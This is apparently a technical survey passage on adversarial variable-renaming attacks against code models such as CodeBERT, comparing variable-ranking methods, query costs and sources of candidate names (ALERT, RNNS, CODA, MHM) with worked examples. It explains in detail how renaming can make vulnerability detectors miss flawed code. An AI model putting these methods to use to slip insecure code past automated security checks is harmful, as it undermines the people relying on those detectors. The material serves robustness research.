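PWVS is Wen and colleagues' adaptation of the text attack PWWS to variables, and it isn't entirely clear which kind of ranking it uses. They write that it recalculates the change in probability after each replacement, which would make its ranking dynamic, unlike that of PWWS. They also give this as the difference between PWVS and greedy search, but greedy search also measures each new name against the program as modified so far.

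### Hiding a name is not the same as replacing it

Hiding a name measures how much the current name helps the model, but an attacker wants to know how much damage a different name could do. A variable called `tmp` may contribute almost nothing to a vulnerability detector's prediction, so hiding it has no effect and it is ranked last. Renaming it to `checked_length` might still lead the detector to treat the function as if it checks its lengths. RNNS and PWWS can detect this effect because they try real names, but RNNS's test names have at most five characters and may be very different from the names the attack uses later.

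Another problem is that the unknown token should almost never appear when the model is pretrained or fine-tuned on ordinary code, because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar names into sub-tokens. The model saw the mask token throughout pretraining, but not during fine-tuning on whole programs. With either token, the attack gives the classifier a kind of input it wasn't trained to classify.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this criticism of masking in general. It gives the example of a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain the model's answer for a word, the method replaces the word with the mask token and measures how the answer changes. But the dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the model's answer for it depends on the model's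 state before this training. The word's measured importance therefore depends partly on an arbitrary answer.

An attacker can live with some of this, since only the order of the variables matters. If hiding a variable lowered the probability by the same extra amount whichever variable it was, the order would stay the same. ALERT's sum removes that protection. Suppose each unknown token lowers the probability by $\delta$ merely because it looks strange, on top of the effect $e_i$ of losing the name at that position. A variable that occurs $o_v$ times then scores

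$$\text{OIS}(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} e_i + o_v\,\delta$$

so frequent variables get a larger bonus. If $\delta$ were 0.02 in `copy_name`, it would account for 0.12 of the 0.15 that `i` scored, and for 0.06 of the scores of `src` and `dst`. Without it, the scores would be 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01, and `src` would come first.

Frequency is relevant because a renaming changes every occurrence of a variable, but ALERT never measures the effect of changing them all together. Hiding every occurrence at once does measure this, and it takes fewer queries whenever variables occur more than once.

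### Do small drops mean anything?

Feng, Wallace and colleagues started from the bottom of the ranking. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text as long as the model's answer stays the same. If importance scores worked as people expect, the remaining words should justify the answer.

The method reduced a question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset that contains this question, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. People scored 31.7% on the reduced questions, compared with 80.6% on the full ones.

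Feng, Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, since the models had never learned to give low confidence on nonsensical input. In another example, the method removed "Broncos" first from a question about where the Broncos practised. A reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. The paper attributes this to a flaw in the model rather than in the importance score, which correctly showed that the model was ignoring the word.

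That distinction favours the attacker, who wants to know what the model relies on, whether or not it makes sense to a person. Overconfidence can still make the ranking unreliable. If a classifier's confidence stays near 0.99 whatever the attack hides, the drops will all be tiny, and incidental differences can determine the order.

*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) disputes the explanation. The models in the 2018 experiments had not gone through large-scale pretraining, and the confidence of pretrained models usually matches their accuracy more closely. Longpre, Lu and DuBois therefore repeated the reduction with BERT and XLNet, which are both pretrained. SQuAD questions still shrank from 11.5 words to between two and three, and in 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original.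 The most common result, at 40%, was an empty question.

The leftover words weren't random, though. When Longpre and colleagues retrained the same model from a different random start, the reduced questions overlapped by 57%, against 14% for randomly shortened ones. Models trained on one set of questions also did far better on reduced questions from another set than on random fragments of the same length. Training a model to be less confident about reduced questions made it 2.7 points worse, on average, on unfamiliar datasets. They found no evidence that poor calibration, missing pretraining or quirks of one dataset explain the effect, and suggest that the fragments may carry useful signals that people can't read.

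CodeBERT has the same kind of architecture as BERT, so its classifiers may well behave similarly, but these experiments removed words from questions and did not test variable names. If the result carries over, an importance score could reflect a consistent pattern in the model's behavior even when the top-ranked variable looks trivial to a programmer.

### Variables that matter only together

All these scores measure the effect of changing one variable at a time, so they can miss variables that matter jointly. Suppose a function has two variables, `buf_len` and `buf_size`, and either name is enough for the detector to identify that the code handles a buffer. Hiding either one alone leaves the probability at 0.80, so both variables get a score of zero and are ranked last. But hiding both might lower the probability to 0.45, in which case renaming the pair would change the label.

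A dynamic ranking doesn't detect this until the attack has renamed one of the two identifiers, so it gives no reason to start with either. After that rename, the other's score jumps, and the attack renames it next.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues saw importance shift in this way in text. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", removing the lowest-scoring word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. They call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that a change that barely affects the model's answer can still reorder the importance of the other words. This is the best argument for recomputing a ranking, though renaming replaces a name instead of deleting it, so it may disturb the rest of the program less.

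## How much does the ranking change success and query count?

Yang and colleagues rank variables to reduce the number of queries and to rename fewer variables, which makes the modified code look more natural. They don't argue that ranking makes a search through all the variables succeed more often. In a two-class task where the effects of the renamings add up, a good order only makes such a search succeed sooner.

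That changes if the attacker can rename only a few variables. The invented function with the variables `len`, `buffer` and `i` starts at a probability of 0.80. The best new name for `len` takes off 0.19, and the best for `buffer` takes off 0.14. If the best for `i` takes off 0.02 and the limit is two renamings, renaming `len` and `buffer` lowers the probability to 0.47 and the attack succeeds. Renaming `len` and `i` only lowers it to 0.59, and renaming `buffer` and `i` only lowers it to 0.64, so both fail. A random order puts `len` and `buffer` in the first two places one time in three.

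Order also matters if the search has to rename every variable it visits, as in ALERT's pseudocode. Suppose every new name for `i` raises the probability, and the smallest increase is 0.05. If the search visits `i` last, the label changes at 0.47 before the search reaches it. If the search visits `i` first, the probability rises to 0.85, then falls to 0.66 and 0.52, and the attack fails.

Finally, the effect of renaming several variables may not equal the sum of their individual effects. In the earlier example with `src` and `dst`, the attack failed because it started with the variable that ranked first. Interactions like this can favour either order, so ranking by importance can raise or lower the success rate.

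### When scoring pays for itself

Without a ranking, the search saves the nine scoring queries on the invented function but may waste time on `i`.

Assume again that the effects add up and that `i` barely matters. The attack then succeeds while it is trying names for `len` or `buffer`, whichever comes later. Suppose the name that changes the label is the second of three, or the fifteenth of 30. These are the total queries, including the first one on the original program:

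| Names per variable | Ranked | Unranked, best order | Unranked, average | Unranked, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 55 | 46 | 66 | 76 |

With three names per variable, even the worst order is cheaper than ranking. With 30 names, ranking saves 11 queries on average.

A wasted visit to `i` uses one query for each of its candidate names, and it happens in four of the six possible orders. If each variable has $k$ names, ranking saves $2k/3$ queries on average, which exceeds nine once $k$ reaches 14. Hiding all occurrences of a variable at once takes only three scoring queries, so ranking this way saves more queries than it uses once each variable has five names. RNNS tests 16 names per variable to rank them, which takes 48 queries, so each variable would need at least 73 candidate names for the ranking to save more than that. This is less of a problem for RNNS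 because it can try up to 360 names for each variable, in six rounds of 60.

More generally, suppose a program has $V$ variables and the attack has to rename a particular $t$ of them. A random order visits an average of

$$\frac{t(V-t)}{t+1}$$

unnecessary variables before it has reached all $t$. A perfect ranking visits none, so it pays for itself if its scoring queries number fewer than $k$ times this figure.

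With ten variables and 30 names to try for each, a perfect ranking saves an average of 135 queries over a random order if renaming one variable is enough, 125 if the attack needs five, and 27 if it needs nine. Scoring the variables takes ten queries if the attack hides whole variables, and 160 if it uses RNNS's test names.

The ranking saves queries only on programs where the attack succeeds. When the attack fails, it has tried every name for every variable with or without the ranking, so the scoring queries are wasted. Suppose one renaming is enough whenever the attack succeeds, but it succeeds on only 16% of programs. The average saving then falls from 135 queries to about 22. If the ten variables occur five times each, ALERT's scoring takes 50 queries, which is more than the ranking saves.

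### A controlled test on code models

In March 2025 Wen and colleagues published a benchmark that splits a renaming attack into interchangeable parts. It includes three sources of names, several rankings, seven search algorithms and a random baseline. Researchers can measure what one part contributes by changing it and keeping the others fixed.

The rankings were tested on all three models and all four tasks, using beam search with a width of two. This works like greedy search but keeps the two best partly renamed programs at each step instead of one. A masked language model suggested the names for two sets of candidates. One set keeps the 30 names most similar to the original name, and the other keeps the 90 names that change the embedding of the whole program least. In the table, "masking" means hiding names, and the "test names" are those of RNNS.

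| Order of variables | Success, masked-model names | Queries | Success, code-similarity names | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, masking | 46.10% | 43,919 | 52.32% | 59,392 |
| Static, test names | 46.55% | 45,999 | 52.48% | 62,258 |
| Dynamic, masking | 46.67% | 54,857 | 52.87% | 70,761 |
| Dynamic, test names | 47.39% | 161,526 | 53.44% | 169,253 |
| Random | 45.88% | 51,365 | 51.40% | 71,917 |

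The ranking made little difference to the average success rate. Static masking beat random order by 0.22 percentage points with one set of names and 0.92 with the other. The largest gap between rankings was 2.04 points, between dynamic test names and random order. Switching from masked-model names to code-similarity names changed the success rate by more than that under every ranking.

Even the 0.92 points depend on the authorship task alone. With code-similarity names, static masking succeeded on 64.75% of authorship files and random order on 60.85%. The three models together classify only about 311 of those files correctly, so the gap is about 12 files. On clone detection, random order did slightly better than static masking with both sets of names. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

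Dynamic test names had their clearest advantage in vulnerability detection, where they beat static masking by about 2.6 points with either set of names. They also used around three times as many queries.

Beam search may hide some of the effect of order, because keeping a second program lets it recover from a bad early choice. But the average also hardly changed with the benchmark's version of RNNS, which is essentially greedy search with variables ranked by test names. With masked-model names, it succeeded on 45.76% of programs, compared with 45.14% for greedy search ranked by masking, and took about 6% more queries.

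Individual cases varied more. With CodeT5, the attack success rate rose from 4.29% to 8.14% on clone detection but fell from 73.79% to 71.84% on authorship attribution.

### The effect on queries

Random order took 17% more queries than static masking with masked-model names and 21% more with code-similarity names. It took more queries in all eight combinations of task and name set, by between 4% and 27%, with the smallest differences in vulnerability detection. Wen and colleagues write only that random order "does not reduce the query count", which understates their result.

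They also describe static rankings as three times faster than dynamic ones. That is roughly right for test names, but dynamic masking is much faster than dynamic ranking with test names and about as fast as random order.

Wen and colleagues' absolute query counts can't be per program, as greedy search's average already suggested. They report 183,042 queries for MHM on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, but MHM's limit on rounds allows only around 3,000 per program. Zhang and colleagues, who define the query count as an average per input program, report 862 for the same attack, task and model.

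Wen and colleagues don't say what they divide the queries by. The counts aren't much higher for problem classification, which has thousands of programs, than for authorship attribution, which has about a hundred, so a counter that kept running from one program to the next probably doesn't explain why they are so large. The ratios within the ranking table are still usable if every row uses the same unit.

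The paper's description implies that the query counts leave out failed attacks. In clone detection, the attack failed on more than 80% of programs, and scoring the variables of those programs saved no queries. If the counts do leave out failures, the saving across all attacked programs is smaller than the table indicates, and ranking may even use more queries than it saves.

### Why text attacks give a different answer

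Yoo and colleagues included a random order in their benchmark of text attacks. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of synonyms, ranking words by hiding them always gave a higher success rate than random order, but also always took more queries per successful attack. With code models, however, ranking saved queries and hardly affected success.

The break-even calculation predicts this difference in queries. A review has many words to score, but strict rules about meaning and grammar leave few acceptable synonyms for most of them. A function has far fewer variables, and each has dozens of possible names.

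*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) tested both situations on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Under strict rules, words had at most 0.72 permitted replacements on average, or 2.63 counting only words that had any. Without those rules, the attack could choose from the 50 nearest words in an embedding space.

| Replacements | Order | Success | Queries | Words changed |
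|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | Ranked by hiding | 17.8% | 30.1 | 11.8% |
| Strict rules | Random | 16.8% | 12.5 | 12.9% |
| 50 nearest words | Ranked by hiding | 99.6% | 153.8 | 16.6% |
| 50 nearest words | Random | 99.6% | 172.8 | 20.2% |

Random order used less than half as many queries as ranked order when there were few replacements, and 12% more when there were 50. The invented function showed much the same pattern with three and 30 names. The equal success rates are less informative, because almost every attack succeeded and ranking had little room to improve on that.

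The effect on success can be much larger in text. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, the gap was largest for attacks on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews using HowNet synonyms. Ranking by hiding words succeeded on 92.3% of reviews, and random order succeeded on 72.3%. The likely reason is that the altered review as a whole has to stay similar to the original. Every replacement uses up some of the permitted change, so an attack that starts with unimportant words may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones. A limit on the number of renamings works in a similar way. Among reviews that every method attacked successfully, random order changed 7.46% of the words and ranking changed 4.73%.

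When queries were limited, random order did better only at the very smallest budgets, because the ranked attack was still scoring words. Ranking did better at all larger budgets. Ranking by hiding or deleting words did at least as well as ranking by gradients in 12 of the 15 cases, so an attacker who can't see inside the model usually loses little when ranking words.

Berger and colleagues also tried an attack that neither ranks the words nor tests every replacement. It visits the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each, keeps it if it helps, and repeats until the label changes. With the 50 nearest words available, it succeeded on 98.7% of film reviews with 15.9 queries, about a tenth as many as the ranked attack used, but it changed 37.5% of the words. If heavy editing doesn't matter, an attacker who wants to use fewer queries may do better to test fewer replacements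 per word than to improve the ranking.

So ranking does reduce the number of changes in attacks on text, the second benefit Yang and colleagues hoped for. The evidence on code is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that successful ALERT attacks renamed about 6.0 variables on average, while MHM, which has no ranking, renamed about 5.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because ALERT was at a disadvantage in having to choose names that resembled the originals, and its figure includes its genetic stage.

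### Which names matter when only a few can change

Du and colleagues tested attacks under a strict limit on renamings as part of a larger 2023 comparison of five attacks on three models: CodeBERT, CodeGPT (which generates text from left to right) and PLBART (which has an encoder and a decoder). The tasks were clone detection, vulnerability detection in Java, and summarisation, where the model describes a Java function in words. An attack on a summary counted as successful if the new summary scored zero on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. The comparison covered more than 150,000 attacked programs and 100 million queries.

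For this experiment they attacked CodeBERT and allowed changes only to identifiers that appear in one type of statement, such as `if` or `for`. A separate category, "method", covers the method's own name and its parameters. The attack could change at most one identifier, or at most three. These are MHM's success rates, with the limit of one before the slash and the limit of three after it:

| Where the identifiers appear | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
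|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 11.01% / 17.90% | 11.16% / 19.81% | 61.32% / 88.81% |
| `return` | 11.08% / 11.26% | 10.60% / 10.60% | 26.81% / 29.77% |
| `if` | 15.07% / 23.37% | 12.38% / 21.07% | 24.81% / 32.40% |
| `throw` | 10.81% / 13.39% | 7.37% / 7.37% | 25.21% / 27.12% |
| `try` | 13.78% / 23.89% | 8.41% / 15.24% | 22.87% / 30.77% |
| `for` | 16.11% / 26.05% | 10.98% / 18.40% | 26.73% / 35.14% |

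In clone detection, identifiers in `for` statements mattered most, whether the attack could change one identifier or up to three. Those in `if` statements came second when the limit was one, but those in `try` statements narrowly took second place when it was three. In vulnerability detection, identifiers in `if` statements mattered most, which makes some sense because programs often use `if` to check their input.

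The method name and parameters had the most influence on summarisation. Changing up to three of them was enough for the attack to succeed on 88.81% of functions, close to the 93.80% that MHM reached without these restrictions. A method's name often briefly describes what the method does, so it is useful to a model that writes summaries. Many renaming attacks change only local variables, so they couldn't exploit this.

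WIR-Random, which ranks identifiers by hiding them, was much less successful than MHM. With up to three changes in `for` statements, it succeeded on 14.29% of clone pairs, compared with 26.05% for MHM. This doesn't show that ranking hurts, because MHM can return to the same identifier many times. The kinds of statement that mattered were mostly the same for both attacks.

The comparison between statement types has some weaknesses. Each row covers only programs that contain that statement. Clone detection has 741 examples with a usable `for` statement but 2,574 with an `if`, and programs with loops might simply be easier to attack. Statements also differ in how many identifiers they contain. In vulnerability detection, raising the limit from one identifier to three made no difference for `return`, probably because most return statements had only one identifier to change. Renaming a loop variable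 also changes it everywhere in the program, including in any `if` statement that uses it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the loop itself.

Du and colleagues use two programs to show why BeamAttack, which takes its order from these results, does better than ALERT. In the clone detection example, BeamAttack succeeds by renaming `w`, `c` and `fw`. They criticise ALERT for renaming irrelevant variables such as `inFile` and `outFile`. But the list they give for ALERT begins with `c`, `fw` and `w`, so ALERT had ranked the same three variables first. Its problem was more likely the new names it chose or how it combined them.

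In the vulnerability example, however, BeamAttack renames `cookies`, a variable that isn't in ALERT's list, and a method, `doSomething`, which ALERT leaves unchanged by design.

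## Where do the candidate names come from?

A good ranking doesn't help if none of the names available for a variable can change the model's answer. The attacker needs a pool of candidate names for each variable, and there are several ways to fill it:

| Source of names | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language model | A pretrained model such as CodeBERT | `bitexact` → `bitextract` |
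| Nearest neighbours by embedding | A collection of programs | `remove` → `delete` |
| Programs from another class | Labelled programs, ideally the victim's training data | `n` → `len` |
| Random choice from a fixed list | A list of names | `buffer` → `qmp_async_cmd_handler` |
| Random characters | Nothing | `pic` → `IXSfZ` |

Most early attacks chose names at random. Du and colleagues list 12 attacks on code models from 2020 to 2022. Eight use random names, one (ACCENT) uses embeddings, and one (ALERT) uses a masked model.

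The attacker can usually generate candidate names on another computer before the attack starts, and query the victim model only when the search tests them. CODA, which borrows names from other programs, is a partial exception.

### Predictions from a masked model

CodeBERT learned to fill in hidden tokens during pretraining, so it can also suggest new names for a variable. Yang and colleagues explain ALERT's method with a variable called `index2dict` that occurs once in a program:

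1. Split the name into its sub-tokens, `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. At each of the three positions, use the pretrained model to list the sub-tokens most likely to appear there.
3. Combine these predictions into whole names, such as `key2map`.
4. Put each new name into the program and run the pretrained model again. Join the embeddings of the name's sub-tokens end to end, and compare the result with the joined embeddings of `index2dict`.
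5. Rank the new names by similarity and keep the best.

For each occurrence, ALERT keeps 30 names from a list of 60. It could build many more, since ten predictions at each of three positions would give 1,000 names.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each sub-token had an embedding of just two numbers, so that a name with three sub-tokens had six. All the vectors here are invented:

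| Name | Joined embeddings | Similarity to `index2dict` |
|---|---|---|
| `index2dict` | (2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2) | 1.00 |
| `key2dict` | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2) | 0.95 |
| `index2map` | (2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1) | 0.91 |
| `file2list` | (0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0) | 0.50 |

For `key2dict`, the dot product is 10 and the lengths are $\sqrt{11}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, which gives $10/\sqrt{110} \approx 0.95$. If ALERT kept two of the three new names, it would drop `file2list`.

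The example keeps the embedding of an unchanged sub-token the same. In a real model, it would shift a little because each embedding also depends on the surrounding tokens.

This way of measuring similarity favours names that keep most of the original's pieces. Suppose a name has $n$ sub-tokens with embeddings of equal length, and the attack replaces one of them. If the old and new pieces have similarity $s$, the similarity of the whole names is

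$$\frac{n - 1 + s}{n}$$

If a variable name has three sub-tokens, replacing one with something completely unrelated ($s = 0$) still gives a score of 0.67. Replacing all three with fairly similar sub-tokens ($s = 0.6$ each) gives only 0.6, so the first candidate ranks higher even if it makes no sense.

Some of ALERT's names look like accidents of this kind. The logs in *attack pretrain models of code* include `oggstream` → `oggrun`, `bitexact` → `bitextract`, and `extradata` → `extadata`, which looks like a typing mistake. That last name could result if the tokenizer split `extradata` into `ext`, `rad` and `ata`, and the model replaced `rad` with `ad`. Short common words avoid this problem when they are a single sub-token, as they often are, because the model has to replace the whole word, as when ALERT renamed `buffer` to `queue`.

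ALERT merges the lists for a variable's occurrences, then removes duplicates and illegal names. If three lists of 30 names share 20 and have no other overlap, the pool has 50 names instead of 90.

A name enters the pool if it suits just one occurrence of a variable, but the attack then uses it for every occurrence. In `copy_name`, the model might generate `len` for the counter in `int i = 0`, where it looks normal. The renamed program would also contain `src[len]`, which looks more like a mistake.

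Yang and colleagues generate names with the same pretrained model that the victim is built on. An attacker who can only query a remote classifier may not know which model that is, but a different one can also work. Wen and colleagues describe using CodeBERT's masked model to generate names, and they attack victims built on GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 as well as CodeBERT.

The ALERT repository stores the candidate names in files that the attack reads later. This saves queries to the victim model but still takes a lot of computation. `copy_name` has 12 variable occurrences, so ALERT may embed up to 720 new names for it.

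Preparing the names in advance also means they suit the original program rather than the partly renamed one. For example, after the search renames `buffer` to `queue`, the next variable's candidates are still the names the model suggested when `buffer` was there. Those candidates may include `queue`, so the search has to check for clashes as it goes.

*CodeBERT-Attack*, from 2023, also takes its names from a masked model, but its code allows at most ten candidates by default. The code also has a merging step with a smoothing factor of 0.1. If that step combines the predictions for all of a variable's occurrences, a name would have to fit reasonably well in every one to rank high, whereas ALERT accepts a name that fits only one.

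Researchers still use masked language models to generate candidate names. MIST, the method in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025), ranks identifiers by importance, uses CodeT5 to predict likely names for the masked positions, and picks one at random. Picking at random avoids the queries a greedy search needs to compare names, but it may miss the most damaging name.

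### Similarity of the whole program

The code-similarity names in Wen and colleagues' ranking test also come from the masked model, but the filter compares whole programs instead of names. If $E(c)$ is the embedding of program $c$, the score of a new name $n$ for variable $v$ is

$$\cos\big(E(c),\ E(c[v \to n])\big)$$

Wen and colleagues generate up to 500 names for each variable and keep 90, whereas their version of ALERT's filter starts from up to 60. They describe this limit as per variable, whereas ALERT's is per occurrence, so the pools in their version may be smaller than ALERT's.

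The filter favors names that hardly change the program's embedding, to keep the program's apparent meaning the same. If the embedding comes from a pretrained model, these names may still change the victim model's prediction, because fine-tuning may have made the victim sensitive to differences that barely affect the pretrained model's embedding.

The program-level filter can let through names barely related to the original. In a function of 300 tokens, a variable that occurs once probably has little effect on the overall embedding, whatever its name. All 500 candidates might then score above 0.99, and the filter would keep the top 90 based on tiny differences. Generating 500 names also means going much further down the masked model's list of predictions, to less likely names.

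The larger pool also triples the number of names that a failed greedy search has to test.

### Nearest neighbours in a corpus

ACCENT uses names that programmers have already written. As *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* describes, it gives every identifier in the dataset an embedding from word2vec, a small network that learns to predict the words near each word. For a sequence of $n$ training tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training maximises

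$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n}\ \sum_{\substack{-c \le j \le c \\ j \neq 0}} \log p(w_{t+j} \mid w_t)$$

where $c$ is the number of tokens it considers on each side. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings.

For each identifier in the program, ACCENT takes the five names with the highest cosine similarity to it, leaving out any that already occur in the program. It queries the victim model with each candidate and keeps the one that most damages the comment the model writes. It replaces single-letter names with another random letter instead. Du and colleagues raised the number of candidates from five to 30 when they compared ACCENT with other attacks.

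In one example, the attack renames the method `remove` to `delete` and the variable `index` to `index1`. The original comment correctly described the method as removing a member with a given name. The new comment is "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)".

ACCENT uses only similar names because the correct comment can depend on the names in the code. In the paper's example, a function `avg_velocity` returns `distance/time`. Renaming it to `density`, and its arguments to `mass` and `volume`, leaves the calculation the same. But a good comment should now describe density, so a model that changes its comment to match has not made a mistake.

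Nearest neighbours don't fully solve this problem. Opposites such as `start` and `end` often appear in similar contexts, so word2vec may place them close together, and swapping one for the other could mislead a reader. The problem is smaller in vulnerability detection, because renaming variables doesn't remove a security hole.

Unlike the embeddings ALERT uses, a name's word2vec embedding is also the same in every program, so `index` has the same neighbours whether it refers to a position in a list or to a database index. But every candidate is a complete name from a real program, so the method rarely produces names like `extadata`.

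Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks had too few substitute names and checked them inefficiently. Their attack, RNNS, uses embeddings to search a much larger collection of names without testing them all.

### Names from programs in another class

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, choose names that the victim is likely to associate with a wrong answer. Their attack, CODA, works like this:

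1. Submit the program to the victim and find the second most likely class.
2. Sample 256 programs of that class from the training set, using only programs that the victim classifies correctly.
3. Keep the 64 that are most similar to the program under attack.
4. Rewrite parts of the program to resemble these 64, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop.
5. Pair each identifier in the program with each new name from the 64, and sort the pairs by similarity.
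6. Apply the renamings in that order until the label changes or no pairs remain.

In step 3, CODA replaces all identifiers with the unknown token before it compares the programs' CodeBERT embeddings. Otherwise, two programs that work in much the same way could have very different embeddings just because their identifiers differ.

Step 5 measures similarity with FastText, an extension of word2vec that also uses the letter sequences inside a word. Names with similar spellings therefore tend to score high.

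In a simplified example, the victim correctly classifies a C function as sorting an array, with probability 0.965. A function in the training set that checks whether a number is a palindrome uses the names `t` and `len`. CODA renames the sorting function's `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, and changes its `for` loops to `while` loops. The victim then classifies the sorting function as a palindrome checker, with probability 0.909. CODA changed both the loops and the names, so the example doesn't show how much the names contributed.

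A vulnerability detector has only two classes, so the second most likely class is always the other one. To hide a vulnerable function, CODA therefore takes names from functions that the detector correctly classifies as clean.

The names also tend to look natural, since they come from real programs and CODA tries the most similar pairs first. But the order depends only on FastText similarity. Unlike a greedy search, CODA doesn't compare the effects of several names on the victim model, so it can pass over a more damaging one.

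Tian and colleagues write that CODA calls the victim only to check whether an attack has succeeded. Their account seems to leave out the queries needed to find training programs that the victim classifies correctly. An attacker could make those queries once and reuse the results for many programs, but would still need labelled data like the victim's.

Strike, a 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, needs no labels. It samples 256 programs and collects names from the 32 least similar to the program under attack. For each identifier in that program, it keeps the 30 names with the closest FastText embeddings.

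### Random names

A random name can come from a list of existing names or be a random string of characters. Yang and colleagues point out that neither MHM's fixed list nor its choice from that list depends on what the names mean.

A name from a list can still carry strong associations. `qmp_async_cmd_handler` looks like a name from QEMU, one of the two projects in the vulnerability data, and its parts suggest a command-handling function. Replacing `buffer` with it gives the victim model a lot of misleading information.

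Du and colleagues limited WIR-Random to 30 random candidates per identifier to make the comparison with MHM fair.

Random strings require no list, corpus or pretrained model. Wen and colleagues included them as a baseline to test whether an attack needs meaningful names. One of their examples renames a parameter from `pic` to `IXSfZ`. There are about 380 million strings of five upper- or lower-case letters, so the attacker won't run out, and the same strings work for any variable in any program.

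The tokenizer probably splits a string like `IXSfZ` into several short sub-tokens with little connection to each other or to the code. Replacing a name with such a string removes the information the old name gave, much as hiding the name does, but is less likely than using a real name to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. A programmer would also notice the string immediately.

Attackers can now use a language model to write misleading names for a specific purpose. In *NameTrap* (2026), an AI agent chooses names meant to lead coding agents towards particular types of security flaw.

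## How does nearest-neighbour search choose new names?

A greedy search tests every name in a variable's pool, so a larger pool requires more queries. Representation Nearest Neighbor Search (RNNS), the attack that ranks variables by trying 16 test names on each, avoids this by testing only part of a very large pool. It tries 60 names, uses the results to guess where a more damaging name might be, and then tries 60 names from there.

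### The pool and its limits

Zhang and colleagues build the pool by extracting every variable name from the task's dataset and removing duplicates. For vulnerability detection, the names come from FFmpeg and QEMU. A separate network, the name encoder, turns each name into a vector. It is a masked language model trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions that CodeBERT was also trained on. Fine-tuning the victim model does not involve this encoder.

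The encoder produces one embedding per sub-token, and RNNS averages them. ALERT joins them end to end instead, so it can only compare names with the same number of sub-tokens. The invented vectors for `index2dict` were (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1.33). Averaging loses the order of the sub-tokens, so `dict2index` would have the same average if each sub-token kept the same vector.

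Searching this pool requires no queries to the victim. If the pool held 100,000 names, each represented by 768 numbers, comparing them all with one point would take about 77 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

A new name $n$ for a variable originally called $v$ has to meet two conditions, where $E$ is the name encoder:

$$1 - \cos(E(n), E(v)) < 0.15, \qquad |\text{len}(n) - \text{len}(v)| < 4$$

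A new name's vector must have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original name's vector, so the angle between them is less than about 32 degrees. The new name's length can differ from the original's by at most three characters. RNNS could rename `buffer` to `queue` if their vectors were close enough, but not to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which is 15 characters longer. Both conditions refer to the original name, so a series of small changes can't take the search far from it.

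### Predicting where to look

RNNS works on one variable at a time. Let $c$ be the best name it has found so far and $p$ the best name before that. The latest step is the difference between their vectors:

$$\Delta = E(c) - E(p)$$

RNNS mixes this into a running average $s$ of its steps, with a smoothing rate of $\alpha = 0.2$:

$$s \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,s + \alpha\,\Delta$$

It then looks a little further in that direction from the best name. The point it arrives at is called the search seed:

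$$e_{\text{seed}} = E(c) + s$$

The next round tests the 60 permitted names with the highest cosine similarity to the seed. The search ends if one of them changes the label. Otherwise, RNNS keeps the name that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then computes a new seed. After at most six rounds, it moves on to the next variable and resets $s$ to zero. In a variable's first round, $c$ and $p$ are both the original name, so the seed is that name's vector.

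The smoothing makes the predictions cautious. After three steps,

$$s = 0.2\,\Delta_3 + 0.16\,\Delta_2 + 0.128\,\Delta_1$$

Six rounds allow five steps before the last seed. Even if all five were identical, $s$ would be only 67% as long as a single step.

The attack uses 16 queries to rank each variable and up to 360 to rename it, so a program with $V$ variables takes at most $1 + 376V$ queries. For `copy_name`, which has three variables, the maximum is 1,129 queries, compared with 373 for ALERT's greedy stage.

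### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a detector correctly labels a function as vulnerable with probability 0.80, and RNNS is renaming the variable `len`. To keep the example small, each name has a vector of two numbers, and RNNS tests two names per round. It skips the variable's current name. All the numbers are invented.

| Name | Vector | Angle from `len` | Probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
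| `len` | (20, 0) | 0° | 0.80 |
| `num` | (20, 2) | 5.7° | 0.77 |
| `size` | (20, 4) | 11.3° | 0.70 |
| `total` | (20, 6) | 16.7° | 0.66 |
| `count` | (20, 7) | 19.3° | 0.57 |
| `offset` | (20, 14) | 35.0° | Too far from `len` |

The attacker can see the vectors from the start, but learns a probability only by querying the victim.

*Round 1.* The seed is (20, 0). The nearest names are `num` and `size`, and RNNS keeps `size`, which lowers the probability to 0.70.

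In round 2, $s$ is 0.2 times the step from `len` to `size`, so $s$ = 0.2 × (0, 4) = (0, 0.8). The new seed is (20, 4.8), at an angle of 13.5°. The nearest names are now `total` at 16.7° and `count` at 19.3°. RNNS tests both and keeps `count`, at 0.57.

If the seed had stayed at `size`, the second round would have tested `total` and `num`, one of which RNNS had already tried. Adding the step replaced that name with a better one.

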